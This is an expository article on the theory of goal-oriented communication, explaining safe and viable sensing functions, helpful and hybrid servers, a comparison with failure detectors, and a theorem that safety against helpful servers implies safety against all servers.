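# Safe and viable sensing functions in goal-oriented communication

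## How the theory models a user who needs help from an unknown server

Goal-oriented communication, a topic in theoretical computer science, concerns two parties who have to work together without having agreed on a language. The user needs help that the server may be able to provide, but doesn't know which messages to send or what the server's replies mean. For example, if a laptop sends an unfamiliar printer a format that the printer can't read, nothing useful comes out, even though every bit arrives intact.

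Claude Shannon's theory of communication, published in 1948, deals with sending bits across a noisy channel and assumes that the sender and receiver have already agreed on a code. That assumption is reasonable when one designer builds both ends, but not when different people build them at different times. Juba's *Compatibility among Diversity* cites the Mars Climate Orbiter, a spacecraft that failed because one team's software used imperial units while another team's expected metric ones.

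The theory began with a rather narrow problem, studied in *Universal semantic communication i* (Juba and Sudan, 2008). A user with limited computing power wants the answer to a hard yes-or-no question, and a more powerful server can work out the answer but speaks a language the user doesn't know. An early draft, *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (Juba and Sudan, 2007), presented the pair as a human and an extraterrestrial talking by radio. The main result concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. For the hardest problems in PSPACE, one efficient user can get correct answers from every helpful server, and no user can do the same for a problem outside the class.

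People objected that the purpose of communication is seldom computation. In his lecture slides *Universal Semantic Communication*, Sudan (2009) phrased the objection as "Who wants to talk to a PSPACE-complete server?" Someone printing a page, for example, isn't trying to compute an answer. Juba and Sudan made a first attempt at general goals in a 2009 report, then joined with Oded Goldreich of the Weizmann Institute. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011), which appeared in the *Journal of the ACM* in 2012, set out the general theory. It adds to the earlier work a third party whose state determines whether the goal is met, and goals that go on forever.

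### The parties and their messages

The third party, the world, stands for everything outside the user's and server's strategies, such as the paper in the printer tray, the weather, the goods in a warehouse, and other programs on the user's own machine. When someone asks a laptop to print an email, the email is a message from the world to the user, and the printed page is a message from the server to the world.

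In each round of communication, every party reads the messages the other two sent it in the previous round, updates its internal state, and sends each of them a new message. A party's strategy is a function, possibly randomized, that takes its current state and incoming messages and gives its new state and outgoing messages. The designer controls only the user's strategy.

The server is useful because its position differs from the user's. It may reach parts of the world that the user can't, as a printer reaches paper, or it may observe or compute more. Goldreich and colleagues don't require the server to be more powerful than the user. Timing can also matter. Suppose the world sends the user a hard question in round r and requires the answer in round r + 2. No server can help, because the question can't get to the server and the answer back in time. If the user has one more round, a server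 that has the answer becomes useful.

The model uses sets to represent two things the user doesn't know. The first is what the world will do, such as which documents will turn up for printing. The model gives the world a set of possible strategies, and the user has to succeed whichever one is in force. Each strategy may also make random choices, but the user only has to succeed with sufficient probability over those. The second unknown is the server's language, so the model defines a server class, the set of servers the user might face. A class might contain many versions of the same printer, one for each file format it could require. An imaginary adversary picks a server from the class and doesn't tell the user which.

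The user doesn't have this problem with the world. Goldreich and colleagues fix the world as part of the goal, so the designer knows how to read its messages and how to address it. Misunderstanding occurs only between the user and the server. At least to begin with, the difficulty is that the user doesn't understand the server, whereas in cryptography, as Sudan remarks, the user doesn't trust it.

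### Why the goal concerns the world and not the meaning of messages

Success can't be defined as mutual understanding, as an example in the 2007 draft shows. Suppose that Alice and Bob have learned a common code perfectly, except that for Alice "left" means right, "clockwise" means counter-clockwise, and so on through a symmetric set of words. Their conversation makes complete sense to both of them, and neither can ever discover the swap unless something outside the words reveals it. So nobody could meet a definition that requires the correct meanings. But accepting anything Bob can't object to is too lenient, because Alice could then succeed by staying silent. Juba and Sudan conclude that the definition has to depend on what Bob hoped to get out of the exchange.

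Sudan formalizes what the user hopes for as an effect on the world, because that effect stays the same when the user's behaviour, the server's behaviour and the transcript of messages all vary. The user changes its behaviour until something works, the server's behaviour differs from one member of the class to the next, and the same successful exchange has a different transcript in every language.

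The referee is a rule that classifies a run of the system as a success or a failure based only on the sequence of the world's states. A goal is a pair consisting of the world (with its set of possible strategies) and a referee. In the printing goal, the referee compares what came out of the printer with what the world had asked for.

The same model covers goals of finding something out. For example, a user might consult a weather server to decide whether to take an umbrella. The user reports its decision to the world, the world's state records it, and the referee checks the record. Goldreich and colleagues distinguish such goals, where the user needs information that only the server has, from control goals such as printing, where the referee's verdict depends on what the server does. They also describe "intellectual" goals, where the user only has to give the world the right message and a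 clever enough user could work it out without a server.

John Dewey held a version of the idea that meaning lies in use in 1925, and Ludwig Wittgenstein later built it into his "language games", such as the one in which a builder calls out "slab!" and an assistant brings one. The theory adds a definition exact enough to prove things about, but it gives up any guarantee that the user ends up knowing the server's language. Sudan, in *Communication Amid Uncertainty*, imagines a tourist asking for directions in a city whose language is foreign to them. Most words of that language never come up in such a conversation, so the tourist never learns them, but this isn't a failure because the tourist still arrives. Juba defends the choice by saying that, without knowing more about how a system is put together, there are no grounds for assuming that a precise mapping from symbols to meanings exists.

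The referee only defines the goal and takes no part in the conversation. The world may send the user the referee's verdict, a hint of it, or nothing. If it sends nothing, the user can fail round after round with no sign that anything is wrong.

### Goals judged once, and goals that go on

The referee judges a one-shot goal once, by the state of the world when the user stops working with the server. The user usually stops by announcing to the world that it has finished, and if it stops too early, it fails with no chance to recover. In Juba's example, the user directs a warehouse robot over a network to move goods from one place to another, and the referee checks where the goods are when the user stops.

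Other goals never end. An office printer receives one job after another, and nobody expects to judge it on a last day. A referee for such a goal has to rule on an infinite history, and for an arbitrary rule of that kind it may not even make sense to speak of the probability of success. Goldreich and colleagues therefore work mostly with compact goals, where a running verdict is enough. After each round, the world's current state yields one of three values: success (1), failure (0) or undecided (⊥). The infinite run as a whole counts as a success exactly when

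- there is some round after which the verdict is never failure again, and
- the verdict never stays undecided forever.

Without the second condition a user could cheat by never finishing its first job, since a verdict that stays undecided is never a failure.

The first condition deliberately sets no deadline for the failures to stop. In one example, the world secretly picks a whole number, and in each session the user guesses and the world replies right or wrong. A user that works through the numbers and remembers which ones it has tried will eventually find the secret and can then repeat it forever. How long that takes depends on the number, so no limit fixed in advance would cover every case, but the user still achieves the goal. A designer may find this too forgiving, because a user that ruins its first million pages and prints perfectly afterwards also meets the definition. For such cases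 the theory has a stricter measure that counts errors, which are rounds in which the running verdict is failure or has been withheld for too long.

The secret-number game is a multi-session goal, and the printing goal can be made into one with small adjustments. In a multi-session goal, the world runs through a series of sessions, each a task of finite length. The verdict is undecided during a session and becomes success or failure when the session ends, so the whole run succeeds if only finitely many sessions fail. How a new session begins may depend on its number but not on how the last one went. A failed session therefore can't harm the next one through the world, but it may still do so through the server, since the server, like the user, can remember everything that has happened to it.

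Some goals are impossible to achieve with any server. For example, if the world tosses a coin each round and the user must name the result before anyone could have told it, no strategy will work. The theory excludes such goals and starts from those a user could achieve with a server it understood. It is about how much the user can still achieve when it doesn't understand the server.

### Helpful servers and universal users

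A user and a server achieve a goal together if, for each of the world's possible strategies, the run succeeds with probability 1. This definition assumes a fixed initial state, but a server such as a printer may be halfway through someone else's job, or may have spent the last hour receiving nonsense from the same user. The theory therefore mostly relies on robust achievement, which requires the pair to succeed from any internal states of the user, server and world, and with any messages still in transit between them.

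Robust achievement makes trial and error possible. Suppose a user strategy robustly achieves a compact goal with a server, but the user follows a different strategy for the first hundred rounds. The good strategy still succeeds when the user switches to it, because it works from any starting state, including the one those rounds produced. The first strategy adds at most a hundred failures, and a compact goal allows any finite number, so the user and server still achieve the goal.

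For one-shot goals the requirement has to be weaker, because a run that starts after the world has already recorded failure can't succeed. The user must succeed, with at most a negligible chance of failure, from every state in which its memory is blank and the world isn't already bound to stop at the next step.

Goldreich and colleagues call a server helpful if at least one allowed user strategy robustly achieves the goal with it. The allowed strategies may include everything a computer can carry out, or only the efficient strategies. This condition is weak in that only one strategy has to work, but robustness rules out some servers. For example, a server that shuts down for good after one malformed message isn't helpful, however well it treats a user who makes no mistakes. Juba and Sudan's 2007 draft considers a subtler case, in which the server finds the correct answer to each yes-or-no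 question, then uses a secret random bit, fresh each round, to decide whether to reverse it. Only a user who knows the bits can make use of the answers. To deal with such cases, the draft requires that the same user be able to get help after any previous history of messages.

A universal user is a single strategy that robustly achieves the goal with every server in a given class. Such a user can exist only if every server in the class is helpful, meaning that some user works with it. Going from helpful servers to a universal user is harder, because each server may need a different user, and a universal user must work with them all without being told which server it has met.

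### Two printers

A class of only two servers is enough to show the difference. In each round, the world sends the user a bit to be printed. The user sends a bit to the printer one round later, and the printer sends a bit to the world the round after that. A round succeeds if the bit the world receives matches the one it sent two rounds earlier. Like other compact goals, this one allows finitely many misprints.

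Printer 0 prints each bit as the user sends it, and printer 1 prints the opposite bit. One simple user, user 0, passes each bit on unchanged, while another, user 1, flips it before sending it.

| | Printer 0 (prints as sent) | Printer 1 (flips) |
|---|---|---|
| User 0 (passes the bit on) | always right | always wrong |
| User 1 (flips the bit first) | always wrong | always right |

Each printer is helpful because some user can print with it. Goldreich and colleagues also give a more realistic version of the bit-flipping example, in which one printer reads PostScript, the other reads PDF, and the user has a text to print but does not know which format to use.

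No user works with both printers, however clever it is. The world sends the user only the bits to print, and the printers send it nothing, so it receives the same messages whichever printer it faces. If its coin tosses also come out the same, it sends the same bits to either printer. One printer prints each bit as sent and the other prints the opposite, so in every round exactly one of them would misprint. There are infinitely many rounds, so at least one printer would make infinitely many misprints. For any outcome of the coin tosses, then, the user succeeds with at most one printer. Its two chances of success therefore add up to at most 1, whereas a universal user would need both to equal 1. The best it can do is pick a printer at random and be right half the time.

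To fix this, the world sends a second bit with each new bit to print, indicating whether the last printed bit was correct. The user starts as user 0 and switches permanently to user 1 if it receives a report of failure. With printer 0, no failure report ever arrives. With printer 1, the first few bits come out flipped, including any already in transit when the report arrives, and every later bit is correct. Reading this report is the simplest example of a sensing function, which is a yes-or-no test of progress that the user computes from what it sees. If the goal were one-shot, with only a single bit to print, the report would come too late to help.

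This user succeeds from the ordinary start but not from every state, so it isn't yet fully universal. For instance, if it started out already switched while facing printer 0, it would print wrongly forever. Letting it switch back whenever it hears of a failure fixes that, but the first reports after a switch still concern bits sent before the switch. A user that acted on those reports would abandon the right choice as soon as it had made it. So it has to ignore reports for a few rounds after each switch, until the reports on the old bits have passed.

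## What the progress test must satisfy

In the two-printer example, the world gives the user the referee's verdict after a slight delay. Most users have weaker evidence. A test can use only the user's own state, meaning the messages the user has sent and received and any random choices it has recorded, while the referee's verdict depends only on the world's states. So the test is a guess at a verdict the user may never see. It can approve while the goal is unmet, which safety limits, or keep rejecting a user that is doing everything right, which viability limits.

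Goldreich and colleagues define each test for a particular user strategy. The test U′ for a strategy U is a function that takes U's current state and returns 1 (approve) or 0 (reject). Different strategies may need different tests, because the meaning of a reply depends on what the user did beforehand. For example, a "yes" from the server is no evidence unless the test can match it to a question the user asked.

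### One-shot goals

For one-shot goals the definitions use the following symbols:

- U is the user's strategy, U′ its test, and S the server.
- W is the way the world actually behaves, one of the possibilities that the goal allows.
- σ₁ is the state of the whole system at the start. It can be any state in which the user's memory is blank and the world isn't already bound to stop at the next step.
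- n is the size of σ₁, for instance the length of the question the user has to answer.
- σₜ is the state at the moment the user stops.
- R(σₜ) is the referee's verdict on that state, 1 if the goal is met and 0 if not.
- μ(n) is the allowance for error. It has to be negligible, which means that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and every other inverse power of n.

The test U′ is safe with U and S if, for every W and every σ₁,

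Pr[U′(σₜ) = 1 and R(σₜ) = 0] ≤ μ(n).

It is viable with U and S if, for every W and every σ₁,

Pr[U′(σₜ) = 1] ≥ 1 − μ(n).

The probabilities are over the random choices of all three parties. A safe test almost never approves a failure, and a viable test almost always approves.

These definitions require the test to predict the referee's upcoming verdict, because detecting a failure even one round after the user has stopped would be useless.

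A safe test approves only when the user has succeeded, but it may still reject some successes. In Juba's warehouse robot example, the goods may already be in the right place, but the test rejects because something blocks the sensors' view of the delivery point. Juba considers this acceptable as long as the user can do something further to get approval, such as clearing the obstruction or having another robot signal that the goods have arrived.

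A server may therefore need to do more to win approval than to help the user. Under the one-sided test that *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) defines, for example, a user who wants to learn new theorems might approve only those that come with a proof. A server that knows many true theorems but can't or won't prove them would satisfy the goal but fail the test. Juba and Sudan call a test and its accompanying strategies "well-designed" when every server that can help can also win approval.

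### Why a test needs both properties

Either property is easy to satisfy alone. A test that always rejects is safe, since it never approves a failure, and a test that always approves is viable, but neither gives the user any information.

A test with both properties guarantees success. Suppose U′ is safe and viable with the same U and S. If the goal is unmet when the user stops, then either the test rejected or it approved wrongly. Viability limits the chance of the first to μ(n), and safety limits the chance of the second to μ(n). The total chance of failure is at most 2μ(n), which is still negligible, so U robustly achieves the goal with S. (In the theory of proofs, soundness and completeness play the same two parts.)

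The always-approving test is safe as well as viable if U already succeeds with every server in the class, because there are no failures to approve. Goldreich and colleagues prove a version of this for endless goals. This doesn't help a designer find a strategy, because they would need to have one already, but it shows that whether a test is safe also depends on the servers and strategies it is used with.

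### An invented example with 20 checks

The two properties often conflict in practice, as in this invented example. Suppose a user has one yes-or-no question that it can't answer and 20 similar questions whose answers it knows. It shuffles all 21 and sends them to the server, which can't tell the real question from the others. The test checks the server's answers to the 20 known questions. A strict version approves only if all 20 are right, while a lenient version allows up to three wrong answers.

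A helpful server that gets each answer wrong with probability 5%, independently, passes the strict test with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. It passes the lenient test, which allows up to three mistakes in 20, with probability about 98%.

Suppose a server tries to make the user accept a wrong answer to the real question. It cannot tell which of the 21 questions is real, so its best strategy is to choose k of them at random and answer those wrongly. The real question is among them with probability k/21, and in that case k − 1 of the checks fail. The largest k that can still pass is 1 under the strict test and 4 under the lenient test.

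| | All 20 checks must pass | Up to 3 checks may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful server with 5% errors wins approval | 36% | 98% |
| Best deceiver gets a wrong real answer approved | 1/21 (about 5%) | 4/21 (about 19%) |

Loosening the threshold makes the test far more viable but about four times less safe. Neither version's error is close to negligible, and adding checks doesn't fix this, because the user must tolerate failures on at least about 5% of the checks, however many there are, to let the helpful server through. A deceiver can then answer about 5% of the questions wrongly, and the real question will be among them about 5% of the time.

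The designer can instead improve viability without reducing safety by keeping the threshold and changing the user's strategy. If the helpful server's mistakes are independent each time it answers, the user can ask every question nine times and take the majority answer. The majority is wrong about once in 30,000 questions, so the helpful server passes the strict test more than 99.9% of the time. The deceiver's chance stays at 1/21, because asking again doesn't help it tell which question is real.

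All of this depends on the server not being able to pick out the real question. If it can, perhaps because the real question is longer or the checks come from a well-known textbook, it answers every check correctly, lies about the real question, and succeeds every time under either threshold. Repeating the procedure with fresh checks is risky for the same reason, because a server that remembers the first batch can identify the real question as the only one that was repeated.

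Whichever server the user meets, safety bounds the chance that the test approves *and* the goal is unmet, but not the chance that the goal is unmet *given* that the test approved. In the example, the best deceiver wins approval in only 1 run out of 21 under the strict test, but the answer is wrong in every one of those runs. To judge how far to trust an approved answer, the user would need to know how likely it was to meet a deceiver, and the theory doesn't assume it knows this.

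A rejection is even less informative about whether the answer is correct. With the original 5% server, the strict test rejects 64% of the time, and the real answer is correct in 95% of those cases.

### Goals that go on forever

Since the referee of an endless goal forgives any finite number of failures, the test can be equally forgiving. Write σ = (σ₁, σ₂, …) for the whole infinite run, with R(σ) = 1 if the referee counts it as a success and R(σ) = 0 if not. The starting state σ₁ can now be any state at all. In the weak version of the definitions:

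- U′ is safe with U and S if, for every W and every σ₁, it holds with probability 1 that if R(σ) = 0, then U′(σₜ) = 0 for infinitely many rounds t.
- U′ is viable with U and S if, for every W and every σ₁, it holds with probability 1 that U′(σₜ) = 0 for only finitely many rounds t.

Safety requires that a failed run produce infinitely many rejections, and viability requires that a user with the right strategy for its server see only finitely many. Together they imply that such a user succeeds, because a run with finitely many rejections can't have failed.

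Weak safety is a very loose requirement. A test that rejects in every thousandth round, whatever the user has received, satisfies it. More seriously, weak safety sets no deadline for the first rejection, so a printer could ruin pages for years before a weakly safe test rejected.

The strong version sets one. It uses the running verdict, written R′ (0 for failure, ⊥ for undecided), and a bound B(n) on the number of rounds the test may take. The bound can grow with the size n but can't depend on how a particular run turns out. Goldreich and colleagues assume for simplicity that the size stays fixed throughout a run and that the user knows it. A test is strongly safe with U and S if some function B exists such that, for every W and every σ₁:

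1. If R′(σ₁) = 0, then with probability at least 2/3, either R(σ) = 1 or U′(σₜ) = 0 for some t ≤ B(n).
2. If R′(σᵢ) = ⊥ in every round i from 1 to B(n), then with probability at least 2/3, either R(σ) = 1 or U′(σₜ) = 0 for some t between B(n) + 1 and 2B(n).

The first condition deals with failures and the second with stalling, as when a printer accepts a job and never finishes it. Both conditions apply in any round, because σ₁ can be any state. For example, they cover a failure in round 5,000 because the state in that round is a possible starting state.

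Because of the words "either R(σ) = 1", a test need not reject if the run recovers. Goldreich and colleagues also state a stricter version without this exception, mainly to clarify the idea. It would require a test to reject because of a failure in the first round even if everything had gone well ever since, which makes tests harder to design for no benefit. The user can't know when the exception applies, though, because recovery depends on the whole infinite future. A test may stay silent after a failure, but from every state, the probability that the run recovers or the test rejects in time must be at least 2/3.

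A test is strongly viable with U and S if there is a function B such that, for every W and every σ₁, the probability that U′(σₜ) = 1 in every round t ≥ B(n) is at least 2/3. The rounds before B(n) are a grace period. The two-printer user needs one because a test that only reads the world's reports keeps rejecting for a few rounds after the user switches to the right strategy.

A probability of 2/3 is enough here, even though the one-shot case requires negligible errors, because the bound must hold from every state and an endless run applies it repeatedly. For viability, there is at least a 2/3 chance from the start that the rejections stop for good after the grace period. If they don't, the same bound applies again from the next rejection. The probability that this goes wrong k times in a row is at most (1/3)ᵏ, which tends to zero, so the rejections end with probability 1. A similar argument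 works for safety, since a failed run contains infinitely many failures or stalls and each gives the test a new chance to reject. The strong version therefore implies the weak one.

A one-shot test with a fixed error rate doesn't carry over to an endless run of sessions. In the invented example, the lenient test rejects the helpful server about once in 63 sessions. If the sessions continue forever, it rejects the server infinitely many times, so it isn't even weakly viable. (The goal would fail too if the user took the server's single answers, one in 20 of which is wrong.) A negligible error rate μ(n) doesn't solve the problem either, because n may stay the same from session to session, and any fixed chance of failure, however small, produces infinitely many failures. Goldreich and colleagues avoid this by letting the user lower the allowed error as it goes, for example to μ(n)/i² in session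 i. The sum of 1/i² over all sessions is about 1.64, so the expected total number of failures is at most about 1.64 μ(n).

A stricter version of the condition helps a designer who wants to limit the damage as well as know that it ends. It replaces the 2/3 by 1 − ε(n), where ε(n) is at most 1/3, and excuses the test only if the whole run contains at most B(n) errors. Under the original excuse, a run could recover after a billion failures without the test ever having rejected. The same bound B then limits the number of errors, the length of a stall and the delay before a rejection, among other things. Goldreich and colleagues acknowledge that separate bounds would be conceptually right, but they use one to keep the notation simple.

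The other refinement relaxes viability by limiting the number of rejections instead of their timing. With probability at least 1 − ε(n), the test rejects in at most B(n) rounds, which can fall at any time. Some good servers need this. For example, a server might help the right user with only five mistakes, the fifth of them in round 10,000. A test that catches that mistake misses any earlier deadline for rejections to stop, but it can still meet a limit on their number.

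### Every server, but only one strategy for each

So far the definitions concern one user strategy and one server. The user doesn't know its server, and will probably have to try several strategies, so the designer has to extend both properties to a server class and a set of strategies. The extension is different for each property:

- **Safety:** for every server S in the class, every strategy U in the set, every W and every σ₁, the safety condition holds.
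- **Viability:** for every server S in the class there is a strategy U in the set such that, for every W and every σ₁, the viability condition holds.

Safety has to cover every combination because the user relies on the test when it has the wrong strategy for its server. If the test could approve a failure with even one combination, the user might settle on that combination.

Viability requires much less than safety. For each server, the test must approve at least one user strategy, but nobody has to know in advance which one. *Brief Announcement* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) summarizes viability for one-shot goals as the requirement that "some (unknown) user strategy" would get a positive indication with the given server. The test may forever reject every other strategy used with that server.

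So a rejection doesn't show that the server is unhelpful. Printer 1 is helpful, but a safe test has to reject as long as the user passes bits on unchanged. A user that took the first rejection as proof of a bad printer would discard a helpful server.

The order of the words in the viability condition also matters. "For every server there is a strategy" lets the strategy depend on the server. Reversed, the condition would read "there is a strategy that wins approval with every server". Since a safe test approves only successes in the long run, that strategy would already be a universal user, and the designer would have to assume what they were trying to build. The strategy must still be chosen before W and σ₁. It may suit a particular printer, but it has to work for any documents the world sends and any state the printer is in when the user arrives.

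In the original definitions, Goldreich and colleagues call a test viable with respect to U and a server class if it is viable with at least one server in the class. This alone reveals almost nothing about the other servers. They separately require that every server in the class have some strategy whose test is viable with that server and safe with all servers in the class. They call such servers "guarded" helpful because the test protects the user whenever the strategy is used with a server it doesn't suit.

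*Semantic Communication for Simple Goals is Equivalent to On-line Learning*, by Juba and Vempala, states the contrast more plainly. It uses a single test for the whole set of strategies, with "for all U" in the safety condition and "there exists U" in the viability condition. A single test is convenient, but one strategy in the set can make it unsafe. In the example of the 20 checks, if one strategy always sends the real question last, a deceiver that knows this can always win approval for a wrong answer when that strategy is used. The designer then has to drop the strategy or give it a different test, even if it would have worked well with every honest server.

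### Harm that the referee doesn't count

A safe test protects the user only against what the referee counts as failure. Suppose a printer prints every page correctly but also sends a copy to a competitor. If the referee checks only the pages, the goal is met, and a test that approves is still safe. Improving the test would not change this, because safety is defined by the referee's verdict, which does not depend on the copies.

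Some of the theory's own examples have referees that are lenient in this way. In one class of goals from Goldreich and colleagues, the world sends the user a message, and the session succeeds if the server sends the world the right output at some point, whatever else arrives. A printer that produced the right page among fifty wrong ones would satisfy such a referee. The forgiveness built into endless goals has the same effect. Under weak safety, if a printer ruins a million pages but the run later recovers, the test need not have rejected even once while the pages were being ruined.

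The designer can fix this by changing the goal. The model allows the user and server to report their internal states to the world, so the referee can take nearly anything into account. But after each change, the designer must check again that the test is safe. If the referee also forbids waste paper, a test that only looks for the right page in the tray is no longer safe, because it now has to count the sheets. Some additions would also require evidence the user can't get. Juba and Sudan observe that goals typically concern the state of an environment that the user may not be able to measure. For example, it is easy to define a referee that forbids secret copies, but the server controls what it reports and can leave out any it makes.

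### A comparison with failure detectors

Distributed systems researchers had faced a similar problem earlier. Juba and Vempala note that a sensing function plays a role similar to a failure detector's, an observation they credit to Boaz Patt-Shamir and an anonymous reviewer. A failure detector is a component that identifies, for each process in a network, which other processes it should suspect of having crashed. When messages can take arbitrarily long, a crashed process looks the same as a slow one, so no deterministic algorithm can guarantee that the processes reach a common decision if even one of them might crash.

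The way around this, proposed by Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, is to give the processes a detector that is allowed to make mistakes, and to define it by two abstract properties instead of by how it works. Completeness requires that crashes eventually come under suspicion, and accuracy limits false suspicions. In the weakest class of detectors they consider, the exact requirements are:

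- **Completeness:** after some time, for every process that crashes there is a correct process that permanently suspects it.
- **Accuracy:** after some time, there is some correct process that no correct process suspects.

Completeness corresponds to safety and accuracy to viability. As with safety and viability, each property is trivial to satisfy alone, since a detector that suspects every process is complete and one that suspects no process is accurate. Accuracy protects only one correct process, so the detector may wrongly suspect all the others forever, much as a viable test may keep rejecting a helpful server under all strategies but one.

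Both theories also require a choice of how long to wait. In the implementation that Chandra and Toueg outline, each process regularly sends a message to say that it is alive, and the others suspect it if no message arrives within a time limit. If a message arrives later, the receiver withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the limit for that process. In many practical systems the limit eventually becomes long enough, although nothing guarantees this when delays have no bound. The choice is easier for a strongly viable test, because its grace period B(n) comes with the strategy and the user doesn't have to discover it through false alarms.

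A bad detector has milder consequences, however. If it misbehaves forever, the algorithms Chandra and Toueg design around it may never reach a decision, but they never reach conflicting ones. A user pursuing a one-shot goal has no such protection, because an unsafe test may lead it to stop and give a wrong answer. If the test isn't viable, the user may search forever. For such goals, a designer who can't fully achieve both properties will usually do better to give up some viability.

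According to Juba and Vempala, the main difference is that a failure detector gives a provisional list of faulty processes, whereas a test gives a provisional verdict on whether the user is succeeding. A list of suspects is enough when the only fault is a crash, because a crashed process stops responding. But a server can fail its user while replying promptly to every message. For example, a printer that signals every second that it is running but prints nonsense would satisfy a detector based on time limits. The amount of evidence a safe test needs therefore depends on what the servers in the class can do.

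## Deciding which servers the test must be safe against

A test needs less evidence when it has to be safe against fewer servers. A designer can apparently leave out the servers that help nobody without losing anything, since no user can succeed with them anyway. If every server in the class helps somebody, the user's problem seems to be finding a common language with the server rather than detecting dishonesty. The test could then ignore tricks that only a hostile server would use.

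If the class is rich enough, requiring the test to be safe only with helpful servers is no easier to satisfy than requiring it to be safe with all servers. Goldreich and colleagues prove that a test that is strongly safe with every helpful server is also strongly safe with every other server, including those built to deceive, apart from a small change in the allowance for error. This is because a server can help some users and deceive others.

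### A printer that deceives only some of its users

In an invented example, a user sends a printer one 8-bit character per round. A working printer prints the character and replies "OK", and the test rejects whenever an expected "OK" doesn't arrive. A dummy printer always replies "OK" but prints nothing. The test keeps approving anyway, so it is unsafe with the dummy. The designer may answer that nobody can print with the dummy, so it doesn't belong in a class of helpful servers.

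A third printer combines these two. When it receives a message of 8 bits or fewer, it behaves like the dummy. When it receives a longer message, it removes the first nine bits and treats the rest as the honest printer would. A user can print with it by putting eight 0s and a 1 in front of every character, so it is helpful and the designer has to include it in the class. But the original user never sends a message longer than 8 bits, so it receives "OK" forever and prints nothing, as with the dummy.

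Goldreich and colleagues call such a combination a hybrid. This one looks contrived, but it relies on the ordinary fact that helpfulness restricts how a server treats users who speak its language, not how it reacts to other messages. A printer made for one format might respond to another by staying silent, printing gibberish or reporting success. A user who doesn't know the server's language has to allow that none of the messages it sends may be in that language.

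This puts the user in much the same position as one who understands the server but doesn't trust it. Juba and Sudan found in their 2007 draft that both users can get answers to exactly the same problems when the server is all-powerful.

### The theorem

The exact statement uses the stricter form of strong safety, which has a bound B(n) on delays and errors and an allowance ε(n) for the probability that the test goes wrong. Suppose a run starts in a state σ₁ of size n where the running verdict is failure. The test U′ violates the condition if

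Pr[U′ approves in every round up to B(n), and the run contains more than B(n) errors] > ε(n).

A similar condition covers stalling. The statement also uses padᵢ(U), which, for each whole number i, is the strategy that acts as U does but puts i − 1 zeros and then a 1 in front of every message to the server.

**Theorem.** Suppose U robustly achieves a compact goal with some server S. If U′ is (B, ε)-strongly safe with U and every server that is helpful to padₖ(U) for at least one k ≥ 1, then U′ is (B, 2ε)-strongly safe with U and every server.

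If padded strategies are allowed, every server in the hypothesis is helpful, so a test that is safe with all helpful servers meets the hypothesis. Juba's 2010 doctoral thesis states a counterpart for one-shot goals, that a test that is safe with all helpful servers is safe with all servers. Juba restates this result in a later survey.

### The proof

The proof assumes that the conclusion is false and constructs a helpful server that violates the hypothesis.

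**A bad server.** If the conclusion is false, there is a server S\* with which U′ isn't (B, 2ε)-strongly safe. So for some behaviour W of the world and some starting state σ₁, the probability displayed above is greater than 2ε(n). Call this probability p. (The case of stalling is almost identical.)

The test fails if U′ approves up to round B(n) and the run contains more than B(n) errors. The first condition is settled by round B(n). The second refers to an infinite run, but if it is true, it becomes certain once error number B(n) + 1 occurs. Let p(ℓ) be the probability that U′ approves up to round B(n) and more than B(n) errors occur within the first ℓ rounds. As ℓ grows, p(ℓ) rises towards p. Since p is greater than 2ε(n), p(ℓ) exceeds 1.5ε(n) for some finite ℓ.

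**A bound on message length.** U may choose its messages at random, so their length may have no fixed bound. But U sends only finitely many messages in ℓ rounds, and each is finite, so the probability that any of them is longer than i bits tends to zero as i grows. We can therefore choose i large enough that this probability is below 0.5ε(n) and that no message already on its way to the server in σ₁ is longer than i bits. Then with probability greater than ε(n), S\* fools the test within ℓ rounds while U sends no message longer than i bits.

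The hybrid server H keeps separate memories for S\* and S. When the user's message has at most i bits, H acts as S\* would. When the message is longer, H removes the first i + 1 bits and acts as S would on the remainder.

**H is helpful.** The strategy padᵢ₊₁(U) adds i + 1 bits to the front of every message, even an empty one, so every message it sends is longer than i bits. H removes the padding, so S's half of H receives what U would have sent. Since U achieves the goal with S, padᵢ₊₁(U) achieves it with H. If a short message is in transit at the start, H may act like S\* for a round, but U still succeeds from the resulting state because it robustly achieves the goal with S.

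When U starts with H in the state σ₁, H sends exactly what S\* would have sent as long as U's messages have at most i bits. So with probability greater than ε(n), the test approves up to round B(n) and more than B(n) errors occur within ℓ rounds. Even if H behaves well after that, it can't undo the errors. U′ is therefore not (B, ε)-strongly safe with H, although H is helpful to padᵢ₊₁(U). This contradicts the hypothesis and proves the theorem.

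The doubling from ε to 2ε allows for two steps in the proof, cutting the run to ℓ rounds and limiting the message length, which each lower the probability by at most ε(n)/2. The doubling is convenient but not necessary. Both reductions can be as small as one likes, so if p is greater than ε(n) by any margin, a large enough ℓ and a high enough limit on message length still leave a probability greater than ε(n). The same argument therefore gives (B, ε) in the conclusion too. This matters when ε is large, because the definition caps ε at 1/3, and doubling that would give 2/3.

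The 2007 draft describes an earlier hybrid server, which answers questions up to a certain length misleadingly and answers longer ones, marked by a row of zeros, as a helpful server would. Juba and Sudan used it to defend their definition of success, which required that no server, helpful or not, be able to mislead the user except with limited probability. They first justified this requirement as a sensible precaution ("Trust, but check") and then showed that dropping it would gain nothing for broad classes, because if any server can mislead the user, some helpful server can too.

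The proof for endless goals had a gap at first. In the September 2009 version, Goldreich and colleagues defined the final server only as one that removes a fixed number of bits from each message. Such a server treats a short message as empty and doesn't reproduce what S\* did, so the proof didn't show that it fools the test. The 2011 text fixes this by stating explicitly that the server behaves differently on short and long messages.

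### What the theorem depends on

The theorem is false for weak safety. One counterexample is a printing goal where the world reports every misprint to the user. Goldreich and colleagues show that, under mild conditions on the allowed strategies, one user can succeed at such a goal with every helpful printer. If this user's test ignores the reports and always approves, it is weakly safe with every helpful printer because no run with any of them fails. But the same test is unsafe with a printer that never prints.

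In this case the proof fails at the step that requires a finite stretch. A user paired with a hybrid misprints until it happens to try the right padding, and prints correctly from then on. Weak safety depends only on whether the infinite run succeeds, and no finite number of misprints rules that out. The milder version of strong safety has the same problem, because the test is not at fault if the run eventually recovers. Only under the stricter version, which allows at most B(n) errors, can a failure be detected in finite time.

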